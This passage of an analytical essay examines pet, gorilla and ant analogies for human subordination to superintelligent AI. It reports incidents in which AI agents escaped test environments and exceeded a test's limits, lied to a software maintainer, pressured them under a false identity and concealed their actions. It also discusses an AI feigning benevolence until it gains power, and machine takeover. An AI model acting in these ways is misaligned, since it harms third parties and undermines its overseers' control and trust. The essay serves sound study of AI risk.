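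### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck tests the argument by replacing the machine with a minimal God, one with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as a friendly superintelligence. This God may never have intervened in the world but could. Although this God is benevolent, humans couldn't control what God does, remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. Each of Sparrow's reasons for step 3 seems to apply, so anyone who accepts the whole argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks many people will find that hard to accept and will have to give up one of the premises.

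He accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate humans, but he rejects the first premise, that humans should want to be free of *all* domination. He suggests instead that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He calls this optimal freedom.

To support the change, Luck describes a future in which humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. If their superintelligence cannot act against human interests, they go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life. A superintelligence that can act against those interests stops them. Luck says this second machine is better, even though it is the only one of the two that dominates humans.

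The comparison with God will not persuade everyone, because someone who agrees with Sparrow can accept that an all-powerful God would dominate us, and regret it. Luck's God is also good by definition, whereas a company would have to find out whether its machine was good from tests it had designed itself, and nobody could undo the result if the company was wrong. This difference matters more to the decision about building such a machine. Luck grants much of this. He does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be a good thing, and says he is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

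The story about aliens also gives less support to life as a pet than it may seem to, because someone could want a machine to have the power to prevent massacres without wanting to be its pet. The machine in the story stops humans from committing an atrocity against others, as police and courts are meant to do. A dog's owner controls far more, including where the dog lives, what it eats and whether it breeds.

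Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Sparrow concedes that humans might in some circumstances be right to agree to become an AI's pet, as long as they recognise the prospect as a threat. Luck accepts that freedom is valuable and that humans would need to gain something worthwhile in return for losing it. They disagree mainly about whether a ruler's good character can ever make up for the lack of any check on the ruler's power.

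### The dog, the child and the citizen

A contented Labrador is the easiest case for Luck. Its owner could give it away tomorrow and so dominates it by Pettit's definition, but the dog doesn't know this and has no plans for next year that the owner could disrupt. Most of the harms in Sparrow's eyeball test, such as worry and flattery, affect only creatures that understand their position. Humans would understand theirs, at least at first. If something then engineered them not to mind, as in Kaczynski's passage, those harms would disappear but the domination would remain. Anyone who would still call this a bad outcome must believe that freedom matters apart from how people feel about their lives.

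Luck himself compares humans to children, drawing on the philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Her argument shows that domination is sometimes right. But she also wants parents to choose the least dominating arrangement they can, and much of a parent's job is to make their own authority unnecessary. A pet, unlike a child, never outgrows its owner's authority. The comparison would support permanent rule by a machine only if adult humans were permanently like children, and Luck says explicitly that he does not argue this.

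Sparrow's view is most convincing in the case of a citizen. A ruler who has been wise and fair for thirty years, but who faces no elections and no court that can overrule her, may well give her subjects better lives than people have in many democracies. However, they have only her past conduct to rely on, and if she changes, or makes an honest mistake about what they need, they can only ask her to reconsider. Even someone who thinks freedom has no value in itself therefore has a reason to want checks on power. That reason is stronger for a superintelligence, because a human ruler will eventually die and her guards might refuse an order.

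### A pet compared with what?

Whether life as a pet would be a good outcome depends partly on the alternative. Minsky and Musk called it lucky because they were comparing it with something worse. In November 2026 an unnamed employee of a large AI lab made the same comparison to the writer Ruxandra Teslo. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent "AI God" was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying (Teslo 2026, *Handing over humanity*). He also thought that superintelligence could no longer be stopped.

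Much of the argument depends on that last belief. Luck compares the decision to build superintelligence to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, nobody sensible would board, whatever the odds. But this holds only if staying at home is possible and no worse. Someone who thinks superintelligence can no longer be stopped can reasonably hope for life as a pet.

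The pet comparison also turned up that month in a public dispute among AI companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly objected to any "handover" of society. Mills also reported that Musk had recently repeated that humans would become "like pet Labradors". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the account of his views. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security.

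People who favour handing over decisions often point to self-driving cars, which make sense once they are safer than human drivers. A driverless car doesn't dominate anybody by Pettit's definition, because the passenger chooses the destination and a regulator can take the car off the road. Delegating a decision makes people more like pets only when they can no longer take it back. Kaczynski's first case describes how they might lose that ability without deciding to, through a long series of delegations that each made sense at the time.

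### What owners do to pets

A speaker who mentions a Labrador probably has in mind a healthy adult dog in a good home. Labradors are gentle and eager to please because people bred them that way. People also bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many struggle to breathe as a result. In the StarTalk conversation, straight after Musk's remark, one of the speakers suggested that the machines would keep the docile humans, get rid of the violent ones and breed from the rest. The transcript has no speaker labels, but Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*, credits the idea to Tyson. The descendants of those docile humans might be entirely content, but their contentment would be a result of the breeding and poor evidence that the first generation had been right to accept it.

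Owners also neuter their pets. After Wozniak made another remark about the family pet in spring 2015, MacDailyNews' *Woz* (2015) welcomed the idea of living like the household's two cats but "wouldn't trust a visit to the vet". Vets recommend neutering, so conscientious owners often have it done, and a keeper's kindness is no protection against it. Unlike a dog owner, a superintelligence could explain the operation and ask for consent, but it would still decide whether to accept a refusal.

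Some owners abandon their pets, or give them up when they move house or have a baby. A dog in a shelter may find another family, but humans whose only keeper lost interest would have nobody else to take them in. After a few generations of being looked after, they might also have forgotten how to feed themselves.

Owners also choose which animals to keep and how many. Someone who loves dogs may have two and feel no duty to house every stray in the city. Similarly, a machine could be fond of humans and want only ten thousand of them. Minsky's "keep us as pets" would then have come true, but for almost everyone alive the outcome would be no better than extinction.

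## Does the fate of the gorillas show what awaits humans?

People who compare humans to gorillas are trying to explain where a machine's power over us would come from, which those who compare humans to pets usually take for granted. In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom observes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, and he credits humans' dominant position to our cleverer brains. He writes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and that if machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, our fate would depend in the same way on what the machines did. The Oxford Martin School's page for the book repeats the passage and the qualification that follows it, that humans have one advantage because "we get to make the first move".

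Stuart Russell gave the comparison its name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he says that about ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. He expects that gorillas, if they could tell us, would have a very negative opinion of the result, since their species has no future "beyond that which we deign to allow".

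Bostrom had said only that humans would depend on the machines, but in 2018 Elon Musk also guessed what the machines would do. He told the television programme *Axios on HBO* that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, humans pushed them into a very small habitat. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees now live in cages and zoos, and that even their jungles are "sort of like big cages". He called this "one possible outcome for us". His remedy was again a brain implant, which his company Neuralink was developing.

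### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become much more intelligent than humans.
3. When one kind of agent is much more intelligent than another, it ends up in control.
4. So humans would lose control to machines.

Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) comes close to stating the argument in this form. He writes that our intelligence gives us power over other species and that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so we face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than ourselves. He does not state step 3, and his conclusion is weaker than step 4 because the problem may have a solution.

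The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. The gorillas appear only in step 1, which is offered as evidence for step 3. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* discusses the same argument with chimpanzees in place of gorillas and calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight".

### Brains or culture?

The best-known doubts about step 1 come from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to knowledge that groups accumulate over many generations. One of his examples of intelligent people failing without such knowledge is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of malnutrition in the Australian interior in 1861, on land that fed the Yandruwandha people. The explorers ate one of the local foods, a fern called nardoo, but apparently did not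 copy the preparation that made it safe to live on.

Some figures in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) support the same conclusion, though he doesn't use them for this purpose. Around 5000 BC, human productive capacity took about two centuries to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level, and now it takes ninety minutes. Growth became more than a million times faster while human brains changed very little.

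But culture needs a certain kind of brain to get started. Bostrom attributes the human ability to accumulate knowledge to fairly minor changes in the size and organisation of our ancestors' brains, which also let them think abstractly and communicate complex thoughts. Gorillas have had just as long to accumulate knowledge but have built up almost nothing comparable.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski thinks a superintelligence would be less dangerous if Henrich is right. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published on his site Idle Words, he says that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds when it is spread across a civilisation. If you stranded Intel's best chip designers on a desert island, he says, it would take them centuries to make a microchip.

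Matthew Graves replied to the talk point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk. He thinks Cegłowski has this argument backwards. A server farm could be thousands of Einsteins rather than one colossal Einstein. Each would receive whatever any other learned, and all would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge, which on Henrich's view is what the gorillas lacked.

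Intel's designers would still be stuck on a desert island, though, mainly because they would have no mines, factories or suppliers, and cleverness would only partly make up for that. Machines that need people to run power stations and chip plants are in the position Butler described in 1863. People would have some power over them until machines could do that work too.

### Could machines be much more intelligent?

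People dispute step 2 less than one might expect. Cegłowski finds the case for dangerous superintelligence "somewhat silly", but he accepts that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He says that before industry, someone who met a cheetah might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can, even though evolution never produced one. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. Carlsmith points out that the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre.

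Russell denies that intelligence is a single quantity, but this matters more to the staircase picture than to the gorilla argument, which only requires machines to be better than humans at whatever brings control. Carlsmith's list of such abilities includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A machine could be far better than any human at all of these and still fail at an everyday task such as finding the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

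### Mice, cats and emus

Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but as Carlsmith notes, they have never controlled the fate of mice. If step 3 were true of any large gap in intelligence, they would have. Control seems to require passing some threshold, probably the ability to build up technology, and humans are the only species known to have passed it. Step 3 therefore rests on a single case. Adding elephants, tigers and whales to the gorillas hardly strengthens it, because humans are the species in control in each example.

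Someone who believes step 3 can answer that a superintelligence would start past the threshold, with human technology already available to it. That seems right, but it is a point about machines, and the fate of the gorillas is not evidence for it.

Cegłowski disputes step 3 with the examples of Stephen Hawking and Albert Einstein each trying to get a cat into a carrier. He says Hawking could model his cat's mind as carefully as he liked, but could not get it into the carrier if it didn't want to go. Hawking was almost completely paralysed, but Cegłowski defends the example because an AI on a server would have no body either and would have to persuade people to do things. Einstein could move, but Cegłowski says he would have needed brute force, and the cat might have done pretty well against him. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the argument in June 2026.

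Graves replies to the first cat example that an AI could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier. People are also easier than cats to control through words, because they understand offers, threats and arguments.

Recent events count against the claim that software without a body can't do much. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a UK government test in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human maintainer got in its way, the agent lied and used a false identity to pressure them. These cases show that a program can act on the world and try to manipulate people, but not that it can beat them, since people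 found out what the programs had done.

The cat examples also concern control over an animal's behavior, whereas Bostrom's claim about gorillas concerns control over their fate. Hawking could not make his cat do a particular thing at a particular time, but a cat that successfully resists being put in a carrier still lives where its owner lives and eats what its owner buys. Humans can likewise decide what happens to gorillas without being able to make a gorilla follow a command.

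Cegłowski's third example is stronger because it involves an army. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill the emus that were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered into small groups, and the soldiers gave up. Cegłowski says the emus won.

Graves replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. They have also learned to modify male mosquitoes so that they father only sons, who inherit the trait. This could eventually wipe out a species. The emus' success did not last either, because in 1934 the government of Western Australia paid bounties on tens of thousands of them. More than a century earlier, hunters had killed off the separate kinds of emu on King Island and Kangaroo Island.

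Rats are still a problem for Graves's argument, since they live in most large cities after centuries of efforts to exterminate them. A far more intelligent species can fail to get rid of one it badly wants gone. But a rat can have dozens of young in a year, while a gorilla has one about every four years. Humans, like gorillas, are large, easy to find and slow to breed, so the gorilla is the better guide to how we would fare.

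### Does a baby control its mother?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, defends step 3 by arguing that exceptions are rare. According to Field, he said at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". In earlier talks, he named a baby controlling its mother as almost the only exception. Egan reports that he wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it will "care about us more than they care about themselves".

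The baby is probably not an exception. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, and by that definition a baby has almost none. It gets milk because its mother wants it to be fed, and if she stopped wanting that, it could only cry. The mother has the power and uses it kindly. Hinton's proposal may still be a good one, but it concerns what the stronger party wants, and humans would remain the weaker party.

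Pets are in much the same position. A cat can get its owner out of bed at five in the morning, but only as long as the owner tolerates it.

Parasites are a better counterexample. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects ants and grows through their bodies. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, clamps its jaws onto a leaf or twig and dies in a good place for the fungus to release its spores. The fungus, which has no brain, works directly on the ant's body rather than outthinking it. Natural selection refined this method over millions of years.

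The fungus that controls ants should give developers some encouragement, because they too can work directly on the thing they want to control. They can change the numbers inside a model, whereas a baby can't adjust its mother's brain. However, the fungus evolved its method through an enormous number of failed infections, and no ant knows that the fungus exists. A superintelligence would know about its developers and might try to stop them.

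Human institutions are the hardest case for Hinton to explain, and they show that step 3 is false as a general rule. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. None of the four commissioners who voted against him was a physicist, but guards and laboratory directors would follow the commission's orders and not his. Less intelligent people overrule more intelligent ones every day in companies, courts and armies, because control goes to whoever other people obey.

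The gorilla comparison may still hold when the gap in intelligence is very large. Oppenheimer was one man who couldn't copy himself, and the people around him understood him well enough to notice if he broke the rules. Carlsmith similarly points out that corporations can do things no individual can, but still run on human abilities and, to some extent, human values. An organisation made up entirely of AI agents would not have those limits. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) hopes that such agents would restrain one another, as people in a community restrain its dangerous members. This could work if several different systems were about equally capable. It would work less well if most of the agents were copies of one model, because they might all have the same fault.

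### Gorillas did not design humans

Humans will decide a great deal about how a superintelligence comes to exist, whereas gorillas never chose humans' goals, trained them or tested them before release. Russell concedes that gorillas had no such control when he says that their ancestors created our lineage accidentally. Even that overstates the gorillas' role, since those apes were our ancestors as much as theirs. Bostrom mentions the ability to shape a superintelligence as our one advantage, and Carlsmith treats this difference as a more important weakness in the argument than the mice.

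How much the advantage helps depends on whether developers can give a machine the goals they intend. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model can learn to give answers people like without learning to share their goals. Field reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, and Hinton regard it as a temporary fix.

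A fairer version of the gorilla comparison would include something like this training. Suppose gorillas had decided which early humans could have children, and had always picked the ones who groomed them best. After enough generations, humans would have been excellent at grooming gorillas. Some might have loved gorillas, while others might have groomed them only to be allowed to have children, and the gorillas would have had trouble telling the two apart. These gorillas would certainly have been better off than real gorillas, who had no such influence, but it is hard to say how much.

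Agar describes a real case in which something like this went wrong. Natural selection made sex pleasurable, which led people to reproduce, but people then invented contraception and kept the pleasure. Carlsmith also finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering". But developers can watch what a model does and retrain it, whereas natural selection has no foresight and couldn't intervene when contraception first appeared.

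Agar thinks Bostrom conflates two claims. The first is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that sets out to exterminate humanity. The second is that humans could do little to stop a superintelligence that did. Agar accepts the second claim but rejects the first. He is optimistic because he expects machines to gain the ability to plan and act in the world gradually, so the first ones with bad goals will be too clumsy to achieve them. His example of a clumsy agent is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it couldn't plan a trip there. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, someone will notice and reprogram it. Agar therefore expects humans to get many chances to correct machines with bad goals, whereas Bostrom fears they would get only one.

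The incidents of 2026 partly support this. Agents misbehaved while they were still clumsy enough for people to catch them, and developers now have a chance to correct the fault. But according to Field, the agent in the British test also tried to hide what it had done. If models learn to conceal bad behaviour before they become dangerous, developers will see fewer of the warnings that Agar relies on. Agar also expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", but the behaviour of today's models comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, so there is usually no line of code to rewrite. Developers generally correct a model by training it further, which raises the same doubt about what it has really learned.

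Agar argues that humans have good reason to expect to work out how to control superintelligent AI, much as they have good reason to expect better batteries, though he does not claim that the danger is zero. Gorillas had no such reason because they never had the chance to work on the problem of controlling humans.

### Who has power, and how they use it

A weaker argument remains after all these objections. If machines become much better than humans at the things that bring control, and no longer need humans to keep them running, then what happens to humans will probably depend on what the machines do, unless developers have given them suitable goals or a reliable off switch. That is a good reason to be careful about building them. It is also close to what Bostrom wrote, which was that our fate would depend on the machines, without specifying in that sentence what it would be.

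A prediction of disaster needs a further premise about the machines' goals. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) supplies one. In its scenario, a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain pursues a goal that almost everyone opposes, and nobody can change the goal or shut the system down. The paper then uses Russell's gorilla comparison to explain why humans would probably lose the conflict, but the comparison doesn't show how likely such a conflict is.

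The recent history of mountain gorillas shows why the extra premise matters. Information Matters notes that they almost went extinct in the 1980s, and that conservation work then raised their numbers to around 1,000. Humans had just as much power over the gorillas during the recovery as during the decline, but used it differently.

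## Why do so many warnings speak of ants?

People who warn about AI often use ants to counter the idea that a machine would have to hate people to harm them, because a builder can destroy an anthill without having any feelings about ants. The gorilla comparison illustrates who would be in charge, but it doesn't explain why a machine would use its power against people. In films, the motive is usually hatred or something close to it. In *The Terminator* (1984), for example, a defence computer sets out to exterminate humanity, and its machines hunt down the survivors.

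The film image of a machine that hates us makes the danger easy to dismiss, because people can reply that software can't hate anybody. In 2015 a teacher of AI and robotics made a version of this argument to Stephen Hawking in a Reddit question-and-answer session, reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). The subject came up in class so often that the teacher called it "The Terminator Conversation". The teacher thought the media had exaggerated the danger, and wrote that software has no motives and no "evil morality" and only optimises a function that people gave it. In the teacher's view, the real danger was that it might behave unpredictably in unusual cases, like any other complicated code.

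Hawking agreed that the machine need not be evil, but replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, which is bad news if those goals don't fit ours. He asked the teacher to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. It would be "too bad for the ants", even though the teacher probably doesn't step on ants out of spite.

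The story works because most listeners care so little about ants that they recognise the engineer's attitude as their own. If a litter of puppies were in the valley, most engineers would delay the flood, and one who didn't would seem cruel. The project also has a good purpose, producing green energy, so the story has no villain.

### Hatred, love and atoms

The argument is older than Hawking's anthill. In the 1970 *Life* article, computers gain control without malice, because they are fast and cheap. The best-known statement of the argument doesn't mention an animal. In a chapter on AI drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People usually cite the chapter as Yudkowsky (2008) because Oxford University Press published the book that year,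 but the draft is dated 31 August 2006.

Yudkowsky meant the part about atoms fairly literally. He was supposing that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things atom by atom. It wouldn't need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Nobody has built such a technology, but the argument doesn't depend on it. It also works with land or electricity in place of atoms, and most later speakers have used resources like these.

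Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues made this argument under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They dismissed as science fiction the idea that AIs would rebel out of "primate-like resentment for their low tribal status". They thought the more plausible danger was that AIs might have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. An AI might, for instance, harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.

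They added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, since it could not pursue its goals if people destroyed it first. The anthill story has no equivalent, because the builders don't need the ants' trust.

### Who flooded the anthill first?

The physicist Max Tegmark told nearly the same story as Hawking in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, a Scientific American interview with the journalist David Pogue. As in Hawking's version, you are in charge of a hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a region, and you find an anthill in the flood zone. Tegmark says you are not an "evil ant-killer", while Hawking's phrase is "evil ant-hater". Both say it is too bad for the ants, and both end by hoping that humans won't be in the ants' position. They are very unlikely to have come up with all of this independently.

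The interview accompanied Pogue's column in the October 2015 issue of the magazine. Hawking's answers appeared on Reddit around 8 October, and Tegmark reposted them on 12 October. Monthly magazines go to press weeks ahead, so Tegmark had probably told Pogue the story before Hawking published it. But Reddit users had posted their questions in late July, and Hawking could have written his answer at any time in the next ten weeks.

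The two men also knew each other. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board. Either could have borrowed the anthill comparison from the other, or both could have got it from somebody else. Tegmark probably used it before Hawking did, but that doesn't show who made it up, and Tegmark did not claim it as his own when he reposted Hawking's answers. Steve Wozniak had already compared humans to ants in March of that year, though he didn't mention a dam.

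Hawking's answers made news around the world. The Independent ran *Stephen Hawking* under a headline claiming that AI could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever, "as humans will be like ants". Hawking had said that humans would be in trouble if the machine's goals did not fit theirs, and he had asked people not to let humanity end up in the position of the ants. The headline turned this condition into a prediction and left out the machine's goals, so cleverness alone seemed to be the danger.

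The article did print Hawking's answer almost in full, so anyone who read on could see that the headline was wrong. But it made a different mistake by saying that the machines might kill us "by accident". Hawking's engineer knows about the anthill and goes ahead anyway. A better-informed machine would avoid accidental deaths, but a machine that didn't care about humans would behave the same way however much it knew.

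### From the dam to the highway

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris used ants in a June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has had more than six million views on TED's website. He too began with the films. In the transcript on Digitalcast, he calls the fear of "armies of malicious robots" a caricature. He says people don't hate ants, and sometimes take care to step over them, but destroy them "without a qualm" when they get in the way of "a building like this one".

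Harris also claimed that "the slightest divergence" between a machine's goals and ours could destroy us. The ant comparison doesn't support this claim. A builder isn't trying to do anything for ants, so the builder's goals differ from theirs by more than a slight divergence. Someone who wanted nearly everything that ants want would probably not build over them. Great power may make small differences dangerous, but that needs a separate argument.

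Elon Musk's version of the comparison uses a road instead of a building. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (dated April 2018 in Ducharme, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*), he said that people who build a road through an anthill don't hate ants. Musk also warned in the film that whoever developed "godlike digital super-intelligence" could take over the world. That is a separate danger, because a human dictator would not be indifferent to other people.

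In a later New York Times podcast, the journalist Kara Swisher reminded Musk that he had first told her AI would treat humans like house cats, and had switched to anthills at a later meeting. Musk repeated that an AI could roll over humanity with "no hard feelings", but added that this was "a risk not a prediction". Tony transcribes the exchange in *Elon Musk Podcast*, a post on a City University of New York blog.

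Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar remark without mentioning ants in Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman*. (Schei interviewed him between 2016 and 2019, according to a Guardian note that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.) He says that humans love animals, but that when we want a road between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". He thinks truly autonomous AIs would by default treat us in much the same way, though he doesn't expect AI to hate humans.

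Sutskever's version is in one respect more worrying than Hawking's, because its road builders are fond of animals and build the road anyway. Hawking's dam engineer feels nothing for the ants, so a listener might hope that a machine with some affection for humans would spare them.

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates it with orangutans. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, but people still clear the forest because they want the land. Soares made the same point without an animal comparison on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). If machines don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect".

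### The argument without the ants

The indifference argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine has a goal that doesn't require humans to survive.
2. More energy, land and materials would help it achieve that goal.
3. Humans are using some of these things, or are in the way.
4. The machine cares less about humans than about what it would gain by taking them.
5. It is powerful enough to take them.
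6. So it takes them, and people die.

The anthill shows that a powerful agent can destroy a weaker one without any hostility. That answers the teacher on Reddit, who thought that software without motives like ours could not be dangerous in the way people feared. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critic who agrees with about half of the book lists among its premises that a superintelligence would "almost surely" want something that destroys us as a side effect. The anthill doesn't support that premise, because it shows only that such an outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

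A biologist on Reddit questioned the second step, writing that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, and that there is no reason to think an AI would be interested in reproducing. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argues that surviving and having more resources would help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would probably seek both. This seems right for open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, but it is less clear for a goal that a machine could achieve quickly with the computer it already has.

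The fourth step is the most important. In a list of claims to which the economist Caplan (2016) replied, Yudkowsky explains it with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Leaving you alive has an "opportunity cost" for such a machine, because it could have made paperclips out of you. (Caplan agreed, at least, that AIs are not automatically nice.)

Let *c* be what the machine would lose by leaving humans what they need to live, and *w* the value it places on their survival, in the same units. It spares them only if *w* is greater than *c*. For Hawking's engineer, *w* is about zero, so he kills the ants if sparing them would mean any loss. For people clearing a forest, *w* is above zero but *c* is larger, so the orangutans lose their home.

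If a machine had to give up very little to spare humans, it might leave them alone even if it cared about them only slightly. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to rule out even slight care, and in the *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". A machine would also have to start on Earth, where it would compete with people for land and power stations, so sparing us would mean giving up more than the sunlight figure suggests.

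The law sometimes makes builders consider animals they don't care about. In 1978 the US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. But Congress exempted the dam from the law the next year, and the reservoir filled. Humans made the law, argued the case and granted the exemption, and the fish had no part in any of it. Laws could protect humans from an indifferent machine only if somebody could still enforce them against it.

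### Ants are doing well

Humans have always been indifferent to ants, and there are still about 20 quadrillion of them, more than two million for every person. Builders destroy individual nests but have rarely wiped out a species. Taken literally, the comparison implies that a superintelligence would kill some people in some places but that humanity would survive.

Someone who expects extinction can reply that ants survive because humans use only part of the world, and because ants can live in the parts we do use, such as lawns and the cracks in pavements. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures. If machines covered most of the planet in solar panels and data centres, we might have nowhere left to live. This is plausible, but it depends on how much machines would build, and ants are no evidence of that.

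Unlike ants on a building site, people might also switch the machine off or build a rival to it, which makes matters worse for them. A superintelligence that had to survive to reach its goal would then have a reason to deal with people even if they were using nothing it needed. They would be more like termites in the beams of a house. The owner may have nothing against termites elsewhere, but will pay someone to kill every one in the building. The owner is watching the termites closely, so this isn't quite indifference, though it still isn't malice.

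### What humans can do that ants can't

Humans build the machines and could try to give them a goal that includes us, whereas gorillas and ants had no way to shape human goals. Soares doubts that developers can reliably instil such a goal, for much the same reason that gorillas, if they had bred humans, could not have told which ones really loved them. His own example is the human taste for sugar and fat, which kept people fairly healthy until they could manufacture Oreos.

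Some failures of this kind would have little to do with indifference. In the interview where he uses the anthill comparison, Tegmark also mentions King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then turned his daughter to gold by hugging her. A machine that took our instructions too literally could cause similar harm while being entirely devoted to carrying them out.

People can also talk to a machine, while ants can't ask a builder to move the dam. Hawking's engineer already knows about the ants, though, so pointing out the nest wouldn't save it. A request helps only if whoever receives it gives some weight to the person asking or wants something in return.

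The most promising difference is that language models learn from human writing. A builder knows almost nothing about what matters to an ant, but a model has read millions of pages in which people say what they want, what they fear and how others should treat them. It also learns by predicting what people would write, and most people who write about wiping out humanity oppose it. This is some reason to expect a model to pick up human concerns along with human language, though it could learn to describe those concerns accurately without acting on them.

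As an example, Soares says that if you ask a chatbot whether to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or that they are the chosen one, it picks sleep. Yet in long conversations with real users, some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap in October 2026, after investigating the test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had lied to a software maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model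 often attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

This looks like indifference in one respect, since Hawking's engineer could also tell you, if you asked, that the flood would kill the ants, and would go ahead anyway. But the engineer would not bother to argue that the ants were fake. Someone who needs an excuse usually cares at least a little about what they are excusing, so the model's bad reasoning might be a sign that it gave some weight to harming people. However, the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. It may have learned from human writing to offer justifications that had no influence on what it did.

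The direct question may also have focused the model on the harm, while the task focused it on finishing. A person absorbed in a job can overlook something they would object to if asked. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and more than one may be. But they show that a model's ability to identify what would hurt people is weak evidence that it will avoid hurting them.

### Humans who work for ants

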